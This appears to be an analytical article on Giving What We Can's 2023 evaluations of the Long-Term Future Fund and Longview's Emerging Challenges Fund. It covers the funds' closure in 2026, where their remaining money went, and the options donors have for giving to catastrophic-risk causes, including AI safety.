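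The argument also requires funders to coordinate well. Townsend saw plenty of indirect evidence that Longview did, such as references to grants whose sizes it had agreed with another funder, but did not check any example in detail. The European grants of 2024 avoid much of this problem, because a large foundation's money is a poor substitute for money from many donors when a group needs many donors to be credible.

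### Conflicts of interest

Giving What We Can, Longview's fund and EA Funds all belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. In 2022, a critic argued in *Bad Omens in current EA Governance* that one board could influence organisations that donors took to be independent, including an organisation that recommended funds and the organisations that ran them. The critic later marked and corrected significant errors in the first version.

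A Giving What We Can researcher replied that the organisation raised its own money, set its own strategy and gained nothing by recommending its sister projects. It had disclosed the conflicts on its page about trusted evaluators. The critic apologised for missing the disclosure but still wanted it displayed more prominently, and another reader asked why it was not on the recommendations page. The critic also doubted that Giving What We Can was well enough protected to stay independent under pressure. That doubt was reasonable, because the reply described only how the organisation was behaving at the time, which a shared board could change.

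When the question came up again in 2023, Hoeijmakers said there was no pressure to recommend EA Funds. Giving What We Can did not recommend two of EA Funds' four funds, although only because it had not yet looked into them. Hoeijmakers also pointed to the faults the team had published about the other two. In November 2023 the trustees of Effective Ventures' UK charity decided to turn all its projects into independent organisations, which they expected to take one to two years (EV UK, 2023). The charity's accounts for the year to June 2025 still described the process as unfinished (EV UK, 2025).

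The conflict of interest was greater with Longview's fund. Giving What We Can had thought of the fund, picked Longview to run it and written its public reports. Townsend, the evaluation's main author, had posted both the launch announcement and the first grants report. Giving What We Can gave up its role in the fund partway through the evaluation, which removed its continuing stake, but the team was still judging a fund it had helped to create. Giving What We Can also counted the fund's close fit with its own goals in the fund's favour, though it had designed the fund to meet those goals.

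The evaluation is more credible because the team asked outsiders to review a draft, including two people from Founders Pledge, which ran a competing fund. Townsend's criticism of Giving What We Can's own work also adds credibility. Longview's internal documents nearly always discussed the case against a grant, but Giving What We Can left this out of the public reports it wrote.

### Unpublished reasoning and missing comparisons

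Donors to either fund could find out who received grants more easily than why. The Long-Term Future Fund used to publish long explanations of many of its grants. abergal stopped requiring them after the report on 2021 because the fund's managers were overwhelmed. She hoped the managers would still write some voluntarily, but few did. The fund kept a public database of grants but also stopped requiring every grant to appear there. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 11% of the money it recommended went to grants it did not report publicly.

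abergal defended both decisions as a trade: less shared knowledge in return for more good grants. Some people will apply only if they can stay anonymous, and every hour spent on a report is an hour not spent on an application. But a donor who cannot see the reasoning has to trust the managers, and the team's evaluation was supposed to make that trust easier to justify.

A commenter on the 2023 results asked Giving What We Can whether both funds should publish more. The commenter noted that the Long-Term Future Fund explained only a tiny minority of its grants and that Longview's reports had a few paragraphs on each grant. Giving What We Can answered many other questions in the thread but apparently not this one. In its evaluation, it did ask the Long-Term Future Fund to record its reasoning better and Longview to write more balanced reports.

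Follow-up was even scarcer. The main independent review of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), looked for public evidence of what the recipients of about two dozen early grants had done with the money, without contacting them. Sempere kept a more detailed version private, partly because a mistaken or harsh review could hurt someone who had taken a worthwhile risk and failed. This is a real difficulty with grants to individuals, though a fund could avoid it by publishing overall success rates. The review also ended before the fund's rapid growth, so it provides little evidence about the grants that donors were paying for by 2023. Longview published updates on its fund's 2023 grants a year later, but it was reporting on its own choices.

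Longview's preference for projects that donors could understand also meant that its fund might pass over projects that were harder to explain but did more good. Townsend acknowledged this and advised donors who expected such projects to be the best to look elsewhere. Longview has since offered private funds to people who give over $100,000. Because it doesn't publish reports on these funds, it can use them for riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects. Smaller donors could support projects of that kind through the Long-Term Future Fund, which is a good argument for having had both funds on the list.

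The team had few other options to compare the two funds with. Townsend knew of only a handful of other funders in the field, and most did not take money from ordinary donors, though Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund did. The team started with the Long-Term Future Fund because its donors already gave the most there, and with Longview because six of the 16 fundraising organisations in its survey had asked about it. It hoped to assess the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund in 2024, but examined Founders Pledge's health fund that year instead and never assessed the other. When the team said it knew of no clearly better option than its two recommended funds, it had not yet looked closely at the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, their most obvious rival.

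One reader noticed that the health fund had failed because of specific errors in its calculations, while the two catastrophic-risk funds had passed despite much greater uncertainty. Giving What We Can's presentation of its recommendations had led the reader to assume that the Long-Term Future Fund was comparable to GiveWell. Townsend, who had left Giving What We Can by then, gave the organisation's usual answer that the best option need not be the best-researched one, so someone very worried about AI might sensibly choose a less thoroughly checked fund over a well-checked malaria charity. When the reader suggested labelling the difference, Townsend worried that a warning could make the funds look worse than they were. But donors can only make that choice sensibly if they know how much less thoroughly a fund has been checked, and a short label would have told them.

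Giving What We Can did not re-evaluate either fund before 2026. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) confirmed that the team had last examined both in 2023 and listed them among its next priorities. The Long-Term Future Fund's chair had announced their departure a few months before the 2023 evaluation came out, and the fund's managers had been changing quickly, so donors in 2025 were relying on a two-year-old evaluation of a fund that different people may have been running by then.

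## Both funds close in 2026, and what donors are offered instead

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026), written by one of them, gives two reasons. The managers had other work that they thought would do more good. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders give money away together. The fund also mattered less than it had when it began in 2017, when few others made AI safety grants. By 2026, several grantmakers ran large programmes for the same kinds of project, and employees of AI companies were expected to give billions more.

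The third reason was legal. EA Funds had merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and many of the grants this manager found most exciting took a lot of legal effort and could hurt the Centre's reputation, because they went to individuals or for-profit companies or funded work close to politics. The manager had started to avoid some of these grants and didn't want to work under the Centre's caution, despite thinking it reasonable.

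The managers closed the fund rather than hand it to new people. They thought its track record mostly reflected their own judgement, so a new team under the old name would start with a reputation it hadn't earned.

Longview Philanthropy explains on its *Emerging Challenges Fund* page that a public fund covering several risks takes sustained attention, and that it is better placed to advise major donors. The fund had granted over $3.5 million from more than 2,000 donors since August 2022, while Longview directed more than ten times that amount in 2025 alone. Longview stopped taking new donations to the fund, but promised to include any already in progress in a last round of grants if they reached Giving What We Can by 30 September.

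### Where the Long-Term Future Fund's balance went

The Long-Term Future Fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers kept control of up to three quarters of this, about $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope. They planned to distribute most of it through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The remaining quarter, about $0.9 million, went to EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund so it could make grants before raising any money.

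In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The Long-Term Future Fund was to put in about $2 million. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million.

Each funder ranks the projects it wants to support and states how much each project should get before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. A funder without time to read applications can instead rank evaluators, whose rankings then determine where its money goes. The first evaluators included Habryka, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and Caleb Parikh, who headed the Long-Term Future Fund. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets.

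Suppose the Long-Term Future Fund, with $2 million, wants to give a project up to $60,000, and Tallinn, with $10 million, wants to give it up to $90,000. They share the first $60,000 one to five, so the fund pays $10,000 and Tallinn pays $50,000. Tallinn then pays the last $30,000 alone. This split stops funders from holding back in the hope that someone else will pay. But Tallinn would have paid the full $90,000 without the fund, so the fund's $10,000 in effect goes to whatever Tallinn supports next. The fund used to be attractive partly because it backed people nobody else would support. In the Commons, it does this only for projects that its managers rank higher than the other funders do.

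Funders normally pay a 5% fee, of which 2% goes to the evaluators. Lightcone waived the fee for the Long-Term Future Fund because Habryka was involved on both sides. A commenter on the closure post approved of the waiver but thought the fee was a smaller problem than the field's size, which meant many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, called the platform "a strong implementation of an urgently needed and excellent idea" in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, but he was one of the first round's paid evaluators. Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants by mid-November.

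### Why the recommendation did not pass to the new fund

The Transformative AI Fund does much of what the old fund did. It takes applications from anyone at any time and mostly makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 to new projects. But it covers only AI, and it has a full-time leader, Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at another foundation.

Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page lists the fund as a supported programme and explains that the 2023 recommendation doesn't carry over because the managers are new and the remit is slightly different. This is the right decision, though Giving What We Can was less strict earlier, when it kept recommending the Long-Term Future Fund while its managers were changing.

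Full-time managers should help with the slow replies that troubled the old fund. But the old fund deliberately relied on people who made grants alongside other work, and the outgoing manager doubted that full-time grantmakers develop the best judgement, because they spend too little time doing research or building organisations. It isn't yet known whether full-time or part-time grantmakers choose better projects.

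The old managers gave the new fund about $1 million, a quarter of their balance, that they could have granted directly. Giving What We Can considers this a positive signal, but it is a weak one, because the manager who wrote the closure post planned to advise the new fund and the transfer was partly a way to spend the remaining money. The same manager noted that the split let the team do this without lowering its standards much.

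### The one evaluator that was ready

Giving What We Can wanted to complete several evaluations in this area in 2026. It approached eight potential evaluators, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. The Transformative AI Fund agreed to an evaluation but had no grants to examine yet, so its evaluation will probably take place in early 2027.

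Giving What We Can aimed to have the nuclear result by December. On 5 December, it still listed no outside fund for catastrophic risks.

The nuclear fund pays for policy research, unofficial talks between major powers and training for technical experts who might work in government. One of its priorities is how AI could upset nuclear deterrence, for instance by making it easier to find and target an enemy's weapons (Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*). Both of its managers also helped run the Emerging Challenges Fund, so Giving What We Can already has some familiarity with their work.

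Longview told Giving What We Can that only about 0.005% of philanthropy goes to nuclear risk and that the field's largest funder decided in 2020 to leave, which halved the field's funding. A group of funders co-founded by Longview received nearly 500 applications in its first round and paid out $5.4 million, though it considered more than $68 million in proposals promising. Those are the funders' own judgements, but they suggest the field could use more money.

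In *join 2000 people donating through the ecf*, Longview counts this fund among its private funds, so ordinary donors would see less of it than of the Emerging Challenges Fund, which it might replace. An independent evaluation is therefore more useful here than it was for the Emerging Challenges Fund.

### $1,000 in September and $1,000 in November

Giving What We Can's own Risks and Resilience Fund stayed open, with different rules for money received before and after 1 October 2026. Here is what happens to two gifts of $1,000:

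| Gift | Where it goes | When |
|---|---|---|
| September | The two closing funds, presumably $500 each | Their final grant rounds in late 2026 |
| November, if the nuclear fund passes | Probably part to the nuclear fund, the rest to evaluators that pass in 2027 | The first part on the usual quarterly schedule, the rest after the early 2027 evaluations |
| November, if the nuclear fund fails | Evaluators that pass in 2027 | After the early 2027 evaluations |
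| November, if the 2027 evaluations find nothing | Any money still held goes to projects the research team picks with expert advice | No date given |

The September split is an assumption based on past practice. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* page shows equal payments to both funds in the June 2026 round.

Some of the September gift may reach the Transformative AI Fund, which Giving What We Can has decided it can't yet rely on. The closure post divides the balance the Long-Term Future Fund held at the time but doesn't mention later gifts. If the managers divide later gifts the same way, $125 of the September donor's $1,000 will go to the new fund, but none will if they grant all of it themselves. Giving What We Can expects the managers to allocate the final balance in a last round, which is consistent with either outcome.

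Older gifts are a clearer case. In June, the Risks and Resilience Fund sent the Long-Term Future Fund $68,672 and £37,835. Any of that money still unspent in August was part of the balance the managers divided, so about a quarter of the unspent amount in effect went to the successor. The sums are small, but these donors chose a fund that was supposed to send their money only where Giving What We Can's research supported it.

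Giving What We Can hasn't said how much of the November gift would go to the nuclear fund, only that it doesn't expect it to be the whole gift. Its donors hold a range of views about which risks matter most, and nuclear policy addresses one of those risks. If the share were 30%, $300 would go to the nuclear fund and $700 would be held for later.

The plan in the last row of the table would be a big change for Giving What We Can. If no evaluator passes, its small research team will have to choose projects itself in the area where it has found results hardest to judge. It plans to consult a variety of experts, and would choose projects itself only until it found an evaluator.

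### Waiting or granting now

Giving What We Can argues that donors use its fund because they want to be confident about where their money goes. It would rather hold some gifts for a few months than make a less informed choice sooner.

The Transformative AI Fund's team argues the opposite. It expects a huge increase in giving from people who became rich through AI, and cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Large funders mostly give to established organisations, of which the field has too few. New ones usually begin with a small grant, perhaps $25,000 for a pilot, and then need time to grow. On this view, a small grant today does more good than the same grant in a year or two, because it helps build an organisation that large funders can support later. The team was raising money when it made this argument, but the argument doesn't depend on who should receive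 the gifts.

Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, applies the same reasoning to global health. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) explains that Coefficient Giving is spending faster partly to create opportunities for future donors. But it is sending that money through GiveWell, whose work it has followed for years, and donors to catastrophic risks have no such evaluator to help them give faster.

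The wave of money is also uncertain. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) put the next wave at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock-market listings. Anthropic had gone public by late November, when *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose most of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted would have guessed more than 10%. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz, the two biggest named funders of the Commons, also had a lot of their wealth tied to AI. A crash would make donations scarcer, which is a reason to keep some money back. But another of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might also mean AI was advancing more slowly and the money was less urgent.

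Others think even a few months is too long. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argued that the chance to slow down AI would probably not last long and that campaign groups needed more money within weeks. Gates founded one such group, and most of the groups in the post wrote their own descriptions, so the post is advocacy. Still, if Gates is right about the timing, an evaluation that finishes in spring 2027 will come too late for some of the most useful grants.

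Waiting will probably do little harm if Giving What We Can keeps to its schedule. The fund pays out quarterly, and it paid out the gifts from its first autumn in the first quarter of the following year. A November 2026 gift would therefore have waited until early 2027 anyway. The fund has also held money for longer, with less benefit from the wait. In July 2025, it paid Longview's fund $325,156, but the Long-Term Future Fund's matching share didn't arrive until December because of the merger between EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

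The schedule could easily slip, though. Seven of the eight evaluators weren't ready in 2026, and Giving What We Can has postponed work in this area before. The evaluations may also be less informative than donors hope, because by early 2027 the Transformative AI Fund will have been making grants for only a few months. The researchers will be able to check the reasoning behind its grants, but hardly any of its projects will have had time to succeed or fail.

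Those findings are probably not worth the delay for donors who already believe that AI is the most urgent risk and are happy to back a new team. Donors who don't want to choose lose little by waiting. They could also keep the $1,000 until the results come out, which gives them the same information and leaves the choice open.

### Alternatives that Giving What We Can supports but does not recommend

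For donors who want to act sooner, Giving What We Can suggests the Transformative AI Fund, the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund and Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. It hasn't evaluated any of them.

The Founders Pledge fund is the closest replacement for the two closed funds because it isn't tied to one technology. This matters most to donors who worry about pandemics, because the Transformative AI Fund supports work on biological risks only where they overlap with AI, and the nuclear fund has a different focus. Splitting a gift between Founders Pledge and Longview's nuclear fund may diversify it less than it seems to, since the Carnegie Corporation of New York names both organisations as founders of the same group of nuclear funders.

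The Transformative AI Fund is the obvious choice for donors who gave to the Long-Term Future Fund because of AI. It plans to publish quarterly reports explaining a sample of its grants, with the first due before the end of 2026. The old fund had largely stopped explaining its grants, so even a short report would give donors more information.

Donors giving over $100,000 can also use Longview's private Frontier AI Fund. One commenter on Longview's donor appeal endorsed the fund and expected it to find AI safety charities where extra money would do a lot of good. Smaller donors can't use it, and since the Emerging Challenges Fund closed they have had no public Longview fund that makes grants across AI safety.
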